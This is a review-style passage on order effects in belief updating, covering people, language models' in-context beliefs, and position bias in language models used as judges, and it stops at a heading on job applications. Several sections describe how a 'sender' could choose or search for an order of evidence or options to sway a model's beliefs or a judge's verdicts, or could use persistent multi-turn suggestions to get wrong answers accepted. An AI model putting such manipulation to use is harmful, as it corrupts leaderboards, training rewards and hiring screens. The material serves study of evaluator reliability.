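Order can change how likely people think it is that a defendant is guilty without changing their verdict. In a 2022 study, Maegherman and colleagues gave 407 law students a murder case with incriminating and exonerating evidence in various orders. They expected a primacy effect but found a recency effect in the ratings of guilt, and order had no effect on conviction rates. A student who convicts only above a probability of 0.9, for example, would acquit at both 0.5 and 0.65. Qiao and Lagnado did find a shift in verdicts, which they think may be because they used more evidence.

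Earlier legal experiments found order effects in opposite directions. Qiao and Lagnado review three studies from the 1980s that found an advantage for whichever side made its case early, though one of these tested the timing of the defence's opening statement, which isn't evidence. More of the studies in their review found recency, where later evidence has more influence, with material ranging from alibis and eyewitnesses to DNA. Some of those studies asked for only one judgment, at the end. In one of them, by Costabile and Klein, participants returned more guilty verdicts when the last witness gave the crucial incriminating evidence than when the first witness did. Waiting until the end to ask for a judgment therefore does not reliably remove recency.

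### Recency in judgments about science

*Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* found that undergraduates and academics both gave more weight to whichever result came last. A failed replication reduced their trust in an effect more than a failed first experiment did. When they preregistered the experiment, the researchers had predicted the opposite, that people would hold on to the result of a small initial study even after a larger one contradicted it.

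Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2025), in *Time for an Update*, found that the latest study influenced people more than earlier ones (a recency effect), even when they saw all the results at once. They showed 297 people without a psychology background 20 invented hypotheses, such as that hungry people are more cooperative than full ones. Each hypothesis came with the outcomes of 4 to 12 fictitious studies, displayed as ticks and crosses along an arrow from oldest to newest. Participants gave their opinion once before and once after seeing the outcomes.

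This finding fits poorly with the belief-adjustment model, which predicts primacy when people make a single judgment about a short and simple series. Poor memory is also unlikely to explain it, because participants could look at the whole series for as long as they liked. Schreiner and colleagues preregistered the experiment but not a prediction about order, so the finding is exploratory.

Giving more weight to newer studies may also be reasonable here. Schreiner and colleagues point out that a new study can build on what earlier researchers learned, so readers may not regard the studies as interchangeable. The same argument could apply to replications, since the word "replication" implies that someone was deliberately checking an earlier claim. But Schreiner and colleagues told participants that all the studies were of comparably high quality, which weakens the case for preferring the newest.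 Experiments with traits and cards are better for showing that an order effect is a mistake.

### Negative items leave a stronger trace

An item's content can matter as well as its position. Burns, Pothos and White (2025) reanalysed experiments in which people received favourable and unfavourable items together in *Dwelling on the bad*. They measured how far the first item shifted the final rating towards itself, compared with ratings of the second item alone.

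In one of the experiments, 299 people read arguments for and against a change in behaviour, such as a new way of dealing with rubbish. The arguments they read first affected their final rating more when those arguments were unfavourable than when they were favourable. In another experiment, participants read two arguments on one side and then two on the other. A favourable first pair had almost no effect, and the ratings were about the same as if participants had read only the unfavourable pair. An unfavourable first pair still lowered the final rating noticeably. The recency effect therefore seems strongest when the unfavourable arguments come last.

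Burns and colleagues argue that stronger unfavourable arguments alone would not explain the result. Every argument appeared equally often in both positions, so stronger unfavourable arguments should lower the average rating by the same amount after one argument and after two. Yet the average was 0.6 to 1 point lower after the second argument than after the first.

That reply works if people average the arguments, but not if they add them up. Suppose people start at 3, a favourable argument adds 2 and an unfavourable one takes away 4. After one argument, half of them are at 5 and half at −1, an average of 2. After both arguments, everyone is at 1. The average keeps falling even though the unfavourable argument's effect lasts no longer than the favourable one's. In the experiment with four arguments, the average fell by about 0.4 points with each one, the steady decline that adding would produce.

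Two experiments with advertisements also found that negative openings swayed people more than positive ones. In one, 54 people rated a combination of a pleasant and an unpleasant image. In the other, 20 people rated each advertisement separately, and this difference disappeared if they had already rated the first one. The pattern is fairly consistent, but it is less certain that negative evidence persists *because* it is negative.

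### When to expect primacy or recency

The experiments support some of the belief-adjustment model's predictions much better than others.

| Situation | Likely pattern | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence, with a judgment after every item | Recency | Fairly firm. It appears with legal cases, abstract tasks and trait lists. |
| A short list of traits, with one judgment at the end | Primacy | Moderately firm. The finding is old and repeated, but recalling the words can remove it. |
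| A complex case, with one judgment at the end | Recency or no effect | Uncertain. Legal studies have found both. |
| A series of scientific results | Recency | Moderately firm, though it may be a reasonable response to newer research. |
| A long series of mixed evidence | Primacy | Weak. It relies mainly on the 1992 model, and the experiments above mostly use a dozen items or fewer. |
| Equally strong items that all point the same way | No effect | Follows from the model, and broadly fits Tubbs and colleagues. |

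Response mode is the most useful of these distinctions, but it can't explain every result. Trait lists and series of study outcomes are both short and simple, yet people who judge them once at the end tend to give more weight to the early traits and the late studies. The meaning of the order probably matters too, since people know that scientists do one study after another, while a list of traits has no natural chronology.

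### Why an average can hide an order effect

The effects so far are averages over groups of people. Sarnoff's card experiment tested the same people with several orders of the same cards, so it can show which of them respond to order. Participants drew four cards each time and stated a belief after each one. The drawn cards stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them.

When the cards were 60% accurate, the average belief in Deck A after two blue cards and one orange card was about 9 percentage points lower when the orange card came last rather than earlier. With three blue cards and one orange, the difference was about 10 points. With 80% accurate cards, it was 14 to 15 points. These averages could mean that everyone gives the latest card slightly too much weight.

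Most participants did nothing of the kind. Sarnoff used a statistical method to divide them into two groups with similar patterns of answers.

| Accuracy of the cards | Participants who depended on order | Participants who mostly did not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14 of 47 | 33 of 47 |
| 80% | 11 of 48 | 37 of 48 |

The order-dependent group's beliefs were 25 to 57 points lower when the conflicting card came last, depending on the version and the sequence length. In the 60% version, they were 38 points lower after three blues and a final orange than after the same cards in other orders. The average drop Sarnoff observed describes neither group. It is close to the drop of about 11 points that would result if 30% of people's beliefs fell by 38 points and the rest didn't change.

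A small shift in everyone's belief and a large shift in a few people's beliefs can have the same average but lead to different decisions. After three blues and an orange at 60% accuracy, the correct belief is 0.69. Suppose ten people hold it, and each chooses Deck A if their belief is above one half. If all ten drop by 11 points, to 0.58, nobody switches. If three drop by 38 points, to 0.31, and the other seven don't change, the average drop is still about 11 points, but those three switch to Deck B. A sender who needs only a few people to change their minds could therefore do better than the average drop would lead one to expect.

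After a final orange card, order-dependent participants often thought Deck B was more likely, even though most of the cards they could see were blue. In the 60% version, their beliefs were within a few points of the correct answer when the last card was blue.

Grouping people by the same answers that are then compared probably exaggerates the contrast a little, since anyone who made a careless low guess after a final orange card would tend to end up in the order-dependent group. But chance can't easily explain the whole split, because people who overreacted to a final orange after three cards also tended to do so after four, with a correlation of 0.72. The exact proportions are less certain, since Sarnoff recruited 60 people for each version and excluded those who made basic mistakes in at least half of their decisions.

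### An effect that disappears after one more card

The large drop was brief. With cards that were 60% accurate, the average belief was about 9 points lower after blue, blue, orange than after blue, orange, blue. A fourth card, blue in both cases, reduced the gap to about 1 point. Sarnoff notes that Kieren and colleagues found the same overreaction and recovery when different people saw each order. To exploit the drop in this task, a sender would have to present the conflicting item last and get a decision before anything else arrived.

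The belief-adjustment model can reproduce the overreaction but not the recovery. If each card is worth 0.3 for or against Deck A, with both sensitivities at 1, the evaluation form gives the observed gap of 9 points after three cards. It then predicts that a fourth card will reduce the gap only to about 6 points. The model also predicts a 6-point gap between orange, blue, blue and blue, orange, blue, but Sarnoff found a gap of 0.2 points. In this experiment, the order effect depends on whether the last card contradicts the others, whereas in the model influence rises smoothly towards the end of the sequence.

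A further comparison shows that the reaction depends on the earlier cards. Sarnoff gave the same people isolated problems with a stated starting probability and a single card, then matched these to the beliefs they had reached during the sequences. In the 60% version, the order-dependent group ended about 19 points lower after blue, blue, blue, orange than in the matching isolated problem. In both cases they started from nearly the same belief and saw the same card, so the difference must come from the run of blue cards before it. The basic belief-adjustment equation cannot represent this, because it uses only the current belief and the new item.

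Even the participants who ignored order departed from Bayes' rule by forming more extreme beliefs after a sequence than in the matching isolated problems. The difference was 13 points after blue, blue, blue, orange in the 60% version.

### Do ability and experience help?

Expertise doesn't seem to be enough to prevent recency effects, since law students and academics show them too. Burns and colleagues also describe a study by Bergus and colleagues in which medical professionals estimated the probability of a disease from a laboratory test and a physical examination. Their estimates differed considerably depending on which they saw first.

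The evidence on whether practice reduces order effects is mixed. In three experiments reported in *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision*, participants learned from repeated trials to judge whether planes were hostile or commercial. On each trial, they saw two clues in sequence, the plane's route and its identification, stated a belief and then received feedback. They still showed recency, even though they had learned from experience how informative the clues were. Recency also persisted in experiments by Tubbs and colleagues after participants had been trained to understand the task and assess the evidence.

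*A Quantum Framework for Probabilistic Inference* gives more reason to think practice helps. It uses mathematics from quantum theory to model judgments in which considering one question changes a person's state of mind for the next, so order can matter. In its three experiments, ordinary probability theory described people's judgments better as they became familiar with a task. Individual differences were also related to scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. The people most vulnerable to order may therefore be those who go with their first reaction to the latest item, though the test hasn't yet been shown to identify the participants who overreact to a final card.

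## How does the order of evidence in a prompt change what a language model believes?

Language models show order effects too, but the direction varies more than it does in people. The same evidence can count for more at the start of the prompt in one model and at the end in another, and the direction can change within a single model when the question changes. A model's "belief" here means the probability, rating or estimate it gives when asked.

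### Why a transformer depends on order at all

In each layer of a transformer, every token in the prompt collects information from other tokens through *attention*, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the tokens themselves. This average doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. Morita (2025) points out in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* that a basic transformer is thus insensitive to their order unless its designers add a *positional encoding*, which marks each token's place in the sequence.

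Most language models also have a *causal mask*, which lets each token draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The mask can create order dependence without any positional encoding. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each token takes a plain average of itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token gives all three equal weight. In the second layer, it averages the three results from the first layer. The first token makes up all of the first result, half of the second and a third of the third, so the position weights are now 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, which is strong primacy. Real networks learn uneven attention and carry each token's own content forward between layers, so the mask doesn't always produce primacy.

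Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, traced order dependence to the positional encoding. They trained small transformers to predict coin flips, with each of four kinds of encoding and with none. Without an encoding, the order of the flips changed the predictions by no more than rounding error. But they had built that version to ignore order, so we can't infer from this result how a language model with a causal mask would behave.

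Their experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, is more informative. They restarted the position count at each example in the prompt, without changing the words or the model, and the variation between orders fell by a factor of 21. In another task, where the first example did matter most, the same change raised the model's average loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Models need information about position in a prompt, and the mechanism that supplies it also makes them sensitive to arbitrary orders.

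### Primacy and recency from memory training

A model's architecture can make it sensitive to order, but training influences which positions count most. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and another was to recall only the last one to seven words.

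Models trained to recall the whole list did so almost perfectly and tended to start from the beginning. Models trained to recall the last few words recalled late items best. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the start and end of the list better than the middle, as people often do. The Llama model trained on both still recalled nearly everything, but it started from either end.

The recency effect is unsurprising, since one of the tasks rewarded it. The primacy effect is more interesting because the whole-list task rewarded every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that one-directional processing caused it, so they gave the same task to T5, a transformer whose encoder lets each token attend to the whole list. T5 recalled all positions about equally well and was equally likely to begin its recall at any of them. A recurrent network, which reads items one at a time,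 did show primacy.

They also disrupted *attention sinks*, early tokens that attract a lot of attention even though they carry little meaning. This removed the primacy effect and impaired recall of the whole list, but did not affect recall of the last few words.

But one-directional processing doesn't always produce primacy. Morita trained two kinds of sequential network to detect whether a number had appeared in a list. A state-space model, which stores the past as a compressed running summary, remembered the earliest items best. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, remembered all positions equally well. These are also tests of memory, and a model that remembers every item perfectly can still weigh them unequally when it forms a belief.

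### The same result in four places

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured position weights for beliefs more directly. The language models they tested estimated the probability of a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. Each prompt contained ten experimental results, one that clearly supported the hypothesis and nine that were neutral. The supporting result appeared in place 1, 4, 7 or 10, while the neutral results stayed in the same order.

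The table shows how much higher a model's belief was, averaged over 768 hypotheses, when the supporting result came first than when it came in one of the other places. Ibis0 is a version of the open model Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained further on this kind of task.

| Model | Advantage of first place, in decibans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, outputs a number directly | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
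| Qwen3, no written reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3, with written reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0, no written reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, with written reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

Four of the seven models changed their beliefs more when the result came first, two changed them more when it came later, and GPT-5.6-Sol showed no clear difference. All the effects are small. The largest, 1.01 decibans, would move a belief from 0.50 to 0.56, and 0.27 decibans would move it by less than two percentage points. For comparison, Qwen3 without reasoning changed its beliefs about eight times as much as the evidence justified, regardless of where the evidence appeared.

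Written reasoning shifted both Qwen3 and Ibis0 away from the first position by about half a deciban. The estimate is precise for Ibis0 but not for Qwen3. The version of Ibis0 with the largest order effect also made the most accurate forecasts overall, so an accurate model can still treat positions differently.

In Ibis0 without reasoning, the supporting result had as much influence in last place as in first, but less in between, so comparing only the first and last places could have missed this effect of order.

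### When the evidence conflicts

A sender has little to gain from reordering nine neutral results, since order effects in people are clearest when strong items conflict. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) describes an experiment with conflicting evidence, in which models read equal amounts for and against what they already believed. Models that read the supporting evidence first generally stayed closer to their original belief. This primacy effect suggests that a sender who wants to change a model's mind should present the opposing evidence first.

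Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, found a less consistent pattern with a version of Asch's experiment on first impressions. He wrote descriptions of 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six traits, three good and three bad, but one description began with the good traits and the other with the bad. He asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose which candidate to interview, then to rate each candidate separately from 1 to 5.

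| Task and result | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice: good traits first | 65.5% | 47.5% | – |
| Choice: bad traits first | 31% | 47.5% | – |
| Rating: higher with good traits first | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Rating: higher with bad traits first | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Rating: equal | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

Claude refused to choose, pointing out that the candidates were identical. GPT-4o preferred the candidate whose good traits came first when it saw both together, but when it rated them separately, it more often gave the higher score to the one whose good traits came last. All three models showed recency in their ratings, unlike Asch's students. The differences are too lopsided to be chance. Gemini, for example, favoured the description that ended well in 118 pairs and the other in 3.

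These models date from 2024, and later ones may behave differently. Still, the reversal in GPT-4o suggests that one task isn't enough to call any model "a primacy model". A sender can't rely on a general rule such as putting the best evidence first, and would have to try different orders on the particular model, with the same question and the same amount of reasoning. This is easy for anyone with access to the model, and much easier than experimenting on a jury.

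### Comparison with a learner that ignores order

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave language models points from an unknown curve and asked them to predict its value elsewhere. They presented the points with the most informative first, the least informative first, or in random order. For comparison, they also gave the same points to a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that starts with a probability distribution over curves and updates it by Bayes' rule.

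The points contained no noise, so each new one could only rule out curves, and the Gaussian process became steadily more certain. The language models' confidence, measured by the probability they gave to their own numerical answers, fell and then recovered. Informative points made it fall sooner. When the uninformative points came first, the models stayed confident for longer while revising their predictions only a little.

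Once all the points had arrived, their order made no difference to the Gaussian process, but it could still change the language models' answers. When Lei and Cooper inserted a point that contradicted the rest, the models recovered least if it came late, because fewer supporting points followed it. Similarly, the card players in Sarnoff's experiment overreacted to a conflicting card, but the overreaction mostly disappeared after one more card. Lei and Cooper asked for quick answers without written reasoning, so a model that works through the points might do better.

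### The martingale test

A language model does *in-context learning* when it picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Several researchers had proposed that this approximates Bayes' rule, and *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the proposal.

Their test uses a consequence of exchangeability. If order is irrelevant, the next observation and one ten places later must have the same probability, because swapping them changes nothing. For observations *Z*<sub>1</sub>, *Z*<sub>2</sub> and so on, this gives

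$$P(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n) = P(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$$

for every *k*. This is the *martingale property*. It implies that a model can't learn anything, on average, from data it makes up itself. Suppose a Bayesian knows nothing about a coin's bias and sees one toss, a head. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 2/3. If the Bayesian imagines that toss, it comes up heads with probability 2/3 and raises the forecast to 3/4, or tails with probability 1/3 and lowers it to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, exactly where it started.

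Falck and colleagues gave language models a set of observations, let them generate more, and checked whether their forecasts drifted. With 50 coin flips in the prompt, most models passed this test when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases.

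Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that uses a language model to fill in the missing half of a clinical trial's data. If the model violates exchangeability, its forecast for one patient can depend on which of the others it fills in first.

Failing the test proves that a model doesn't treat the data as exchangeable, but a model can pass and still be affected by order. The fixed-fraction learner from the first section passes, even though its final belief depends heavily on order. If its belief is 0.5 and it moves halfway towards each signal, an imagined signal takes it to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability, so its expected belief stays at 0.5.

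Networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction seem to do better. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of such networks, reports that the networks' forecasts narrowed slightly over the first few imagined observations and then stopped drifting.

### How much does the failure cost?

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian, but argue that the important question is how much accuracy the models lose as a result. They measure this in bits, as a model's extra loss compared with a Bayesian on the same predictions. With 256 coin flips in the prompt, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version, after a small adjustment that kept the models from giving any outcome a probability near zero.

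They also prove that the average loss over different orders equals the loss from averaging the model's predictions over all the orders, plus the extra loss from using a single order. This extra loss is zero only if the order makes no difference. Suppose the correct probability is 0.8, and a model says 0.7 after one order and 0.9 after another. The averaged prediction is exactly right, so the whole loss comes from order. It is only about 0.05 bits, even though the two answers are 20 percentage points apart.

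A small loss is weak evidence that a sender can't manipulate a model through order. Chlon and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far predictions can vary between orders at a given loss. At 0.020 bits, the limit allows a root-mean-square difference of about 17 percentage points between two random orders on a yes-or-no prediction. The actual variation may be much smaller, but a sender can search for an unusually effective order, and it is hard to infer that order's effect from an average. In the small transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained on coin flips, the worst order sampled had roughly three to five times the loss of the average prediction.

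Using a single order also increased the loss more with real documents. On 3,059 factual questions, each with 3 to 60 passages of evidence, averaging over orders reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss by 0.15 bits per token. It reduced the loss of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, by only about a tenth as much. On multiple-choice questions with eight worked examples in the prompt, reordering the examples typically changed the probability of the correct answer by less than two percentage points. Most of the wrong answers were wrong in every order tested.

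### The form of earlier evidence

A sender can also change how well early evidence withstands later evidence by changing the format of the early evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list of heads and tails or as a count of each. It then added 16 new tosses and measured how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to each model. For a Bayesian, the old evidence is worth 64 new tosses in either format. For the models, it was worth between 20 and 53 as a list and between 9 and 151 as a count. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest.

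Suppose 75% of the first 64 tosses and 25% of the next 16 were heads. With the later tosses counted in full, the estimated probability of heads is 0.65 if the first 64 count as 64, 0.43 if they count as 9, and 0.70 if they count as 151. The weight a model gives to evidence therefore depends on how the evidence is written as well as where it appears in the prompt. When the models wrote out the counts before answering, the first 64 tosses counted as between 58 and 67 in either form.

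### The order of the questions

A model's earlier answers become part of the prompt for its next answer, so the order of questions can matter even when the evidence stays the same. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They asked how likely each person was to be the doctor, before and after revealing that one of them had performed surgery. They also asked what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery, either at the start or at the end.

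When that question came first, Claude was 100% certain of its final answer in all 210 conversations. When it came last, Claude's median certainty was 95%. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the two sets of answers don't overlap, the effect of question order was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people in an earlier study.

The models almost always gave 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery. Once Claude had given that answer, Bayes' rule required it to be certain that whoever had performed surgery was the doctor. Its answers were more consistent with Bayes' rule when the question about percentages came first, but they relied on an implausibly exact zero. Someone could get a confident answer by first asking a question that seems harmless. White and colleagues found a similar effect in people, who react more strongly to a second item if they have rated the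 first.

*DERELAB* (2026) reports that language models handle new information better when it fits their current conclusion than when it conflicts with it. Reversing the order of two questions left this gap unchanged or widened it in all six models tested this way. The reversal did change how accurately most of them described the effect of the new information.

### Evidence spread over several turns

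In conversation, evidence often arrives a piece at a time, and the model replies after each piece. Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 600 tasks, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but only the last piece reveals that two melt every 15 minutes. Answering before then gives three hours, but the correct answer is five.

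Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% worse when the instruction arrived in pieces over several turns than when it arrived all at once. Models given all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their usual performance, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop. Two turns were enough to cause it. The best runs were only somewhat worse than with the whole instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. In the two models tested with randomness turned down to zero, that gap was still about 30 percentage points.

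This is mainly an effect of response mode, because Laban and Hayashi didn't compare different orders of the same pieces. Qiao and Lagnado found that judging evidence step by step makes people favour what they heard last. Language models also gave too much weight to the last turn, but they did the same with the first turn and neglected the middle. Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the damage to models guessing at missing details, offering a full solution too soon, and then relying on it even after new information contradicts it.

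*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports that explanation. Deleting the model's earlier replies from the conversation, while keeping the user's messages the same, recovered part of the lost performance on mathematics problems. For example, a model may invent a detail in an earlier reply and build on it for several turns, or carry forward a mistaken argument until it concludes that the problem is impossible. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that further training closed 75% to 100% of the gap on mathematics, so the weakness isn't inherent in conversation.

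Splitting the text across turns may itself make a model's answers worse. *MARS-Bench* (2025) tested models with questions about sports matches, giving them identical play-by-play records in 1, 10 or 20 turns. The models answered worse when there were more turns. The paper suggests that the markers between turns absorb attention that would otherwise go to the content.

A persistent user can also exploit a model's tendency to change its answer. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions and presented the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once. The models became less accurate and less able to resist wrong suggestions. Some that had at first declined to answer later accepted a suggestion up to half the time, and they accepted wrong suggestions almost as often as right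 ones.

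## How far does the order of options sway a language model acting as judge?

Developers often use a language model as a judge, for instance by showing it two answers to a question and asking which is better. As *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) notes, they use these verdicts to rank models on leaderboards, pick the best of several drafts and provide rewards for training other models. Some employers use similar judges to filter job applications. A model has *position bias* if it tends to favour an option because of its position in the prompt. A sender who controls the order can then get a favourable verdict without improving the option.

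### Flips and leans

The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the verdict changes when the two options swap places. The *lean* is how far the first-placed option's share of wins, counted over both orders, is from one half.

Suppose a judge picks the better option in 80 of 100 pairs and always picks the first option in the other 20. Reversing the order changes its verdict on those 20 pairs, so its flip rate is 20%. Over the 200 verdicts in both orders, the first option wins 80 + 40 = 120, or 60%, which is a lean of 10 points above an even split. A sender who always puts their own option first wins all 20 of the pairs decided by order, compared with about 10 if the order were random.

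Now suppose the judge always picks the first option in 10 of those pairs and the second in the other 10. The flip rate is still 20%, but the lean is zero, so a sender gains nothing by always going first. The lean limits what a sender can gain from a simple rule like this, but a sender who can run the judge beforehand can find the better order for each pair and win all 20, which is the limit set by the flip rate.

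Reversing the order of the options can change a language model's decisions even when the model favors neither position overall. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal disputes, then reversed the order of the two parties and their arguments. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge, the first party won 49.6% of the time, but 27% of the results changed. Some of those changes may be random, since this model was only 85% consistent without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 97% consistent without arguments, and reversing the order changed 18% of its results.

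Asking a judge the same question twice in the same order helps to separate the effect of order from random variation. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) did this in *Will the Judge Flip?* with four small open models on 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the prompt changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model.

### The first reports

In a 2023 test of three language models as judges, the order of two similar answers swayed most of the verdicts from two of the models. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to get pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in 75% of cases, partly because it preferred the name "Assistant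 A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, used ChatGPT to compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Although the prompt included an instruction not to let the order affect the judgment, Vicuna won 2 of the 80 comparisons when its answer came first and 66 when it came second. Someone promoting either model could have reported a large win for it by choosing the order. GPT-4, when used as the judge, tended to favour the first answer.

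### Newer judges flip less often

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured flip rates for 17 judges on two sets of questions, MT-Bench and JudgeBench. MT-Bench questions are open-ended, with human preferences as the standard, while each pair in JudgeBench has an objectively correct choice. The table shows eight of the judges.

| Judge | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Flip rate on JudgeBench |
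|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |

The judges that flip least on JudgeBench are also the most accurate on it. Part of that link is automatic, because a judge that flips on a question with one correct answer must be wrong in at least one of the two orders. GPT-4o-mini has a flip rate of 38%, so its accuracy averaged over the two orders can't exceed 81%.

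A judge can also give very consistent verdicts when rerun and still be badly biased by order. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B gave the most consistent verdicts of the 17 judges when the same prompt was repeated, yet it had the highest flip rate. A developer who tests a judge only by rerunning it would miss this bias. Norman and colleagues also report leans, but these are harder to interpret. Qwen's lean is 19 points, about the same as its flip rate, whereas a judge that always picks a winner can't have a lean larger than half its flip rate. MT-Bench allows ties, which may distort the figure.

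In the most recent comparison, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs and measured how many verdicts changed, then subtracted the share that changed when they repeated the same prompt. After this correction, swapping changed 37% of verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, the two judges from 2024. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it changed at most 6%. If that is the true flip rate, someone who controls the order could win at most about 3 more comparisons in 100 than they would with a random order.

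Position bias may return as developers switch to cheaper judges. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which give a probability for each option without writing any text. The typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much as these models. All eight had a position bias, and as many as 24 verdicts in 100 changed, even though every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

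A low flip rate on one task also doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had flip rates of 12% and 16%. *BayesJudge* (2026) had the same model compare summaries and found 908 pairs in which its answer depended on the order. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first in one.

### Close calls

Swapping the order of the options changes a judge's verdict mostly when the options are close in quality. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 contradicted itself on 46% of comparisons between Vicuna and ChatGPT but on only 5% of those between Vicuna and the much weaker Alpaca-13B. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested this with 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. The study compared the quarter of pairs closest in that ranking with the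 quarter furthest apart.

| Judge | Flip rate, closest pairs | Flip rate, furthest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27% | 3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91% | 54% |

Brocai and Becker argue that flip rates make judges look worse than they are, because choosing the wrong one of two almost equally good texts hardly affects a ranking of all 200. Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78% of all pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 22%, but their overall rankings matched the teachers' about equally well.

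This is convincing if each pair appears in both orders, as it did in their experiment, because the errors then largely cancel. It is much less reassuring if a sender controls the order, because the sender can make all the errors favour the same option. This matters near the top of a leaderboard, where competitors are often close in quality.

The favoured position can also change with the task. When GPT-5.4-mini flipped, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on the school texts but only 3% of the time on a set of student essays. Both Ministral models reversed in the same way. A sender who learned the favoured position from one collection and relied on it in the other would have helped the opponent.

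### Does written reasoning help?

There is little evidence that reasoning reduces position bias. Wang and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT for an explanation before the scores, instead of after them, raised its agreement with human judges from 44% to 53%. But agreement measures accuracy, and a judge can become more accurate without becoming less sensitive to order. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), reasoning made a Qwen model more accurate on multiple-choice questions but had no clear effect on its flip rate.

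Both of the legal judges described above had reasoning switched on, and they still changed 18% and 27% of their results. Norman and colleagues suppressed built-in reasoning, so their flip rates don't show whether reasoning reduces the bias. Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict and flipped less than the decision models, which wrote nothing. However, the two groups also differ in training and in how they receive the question. In one of the models that Igoe and colleagues tested, reasoning reversed the bias instead of removing it.

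### Job applications

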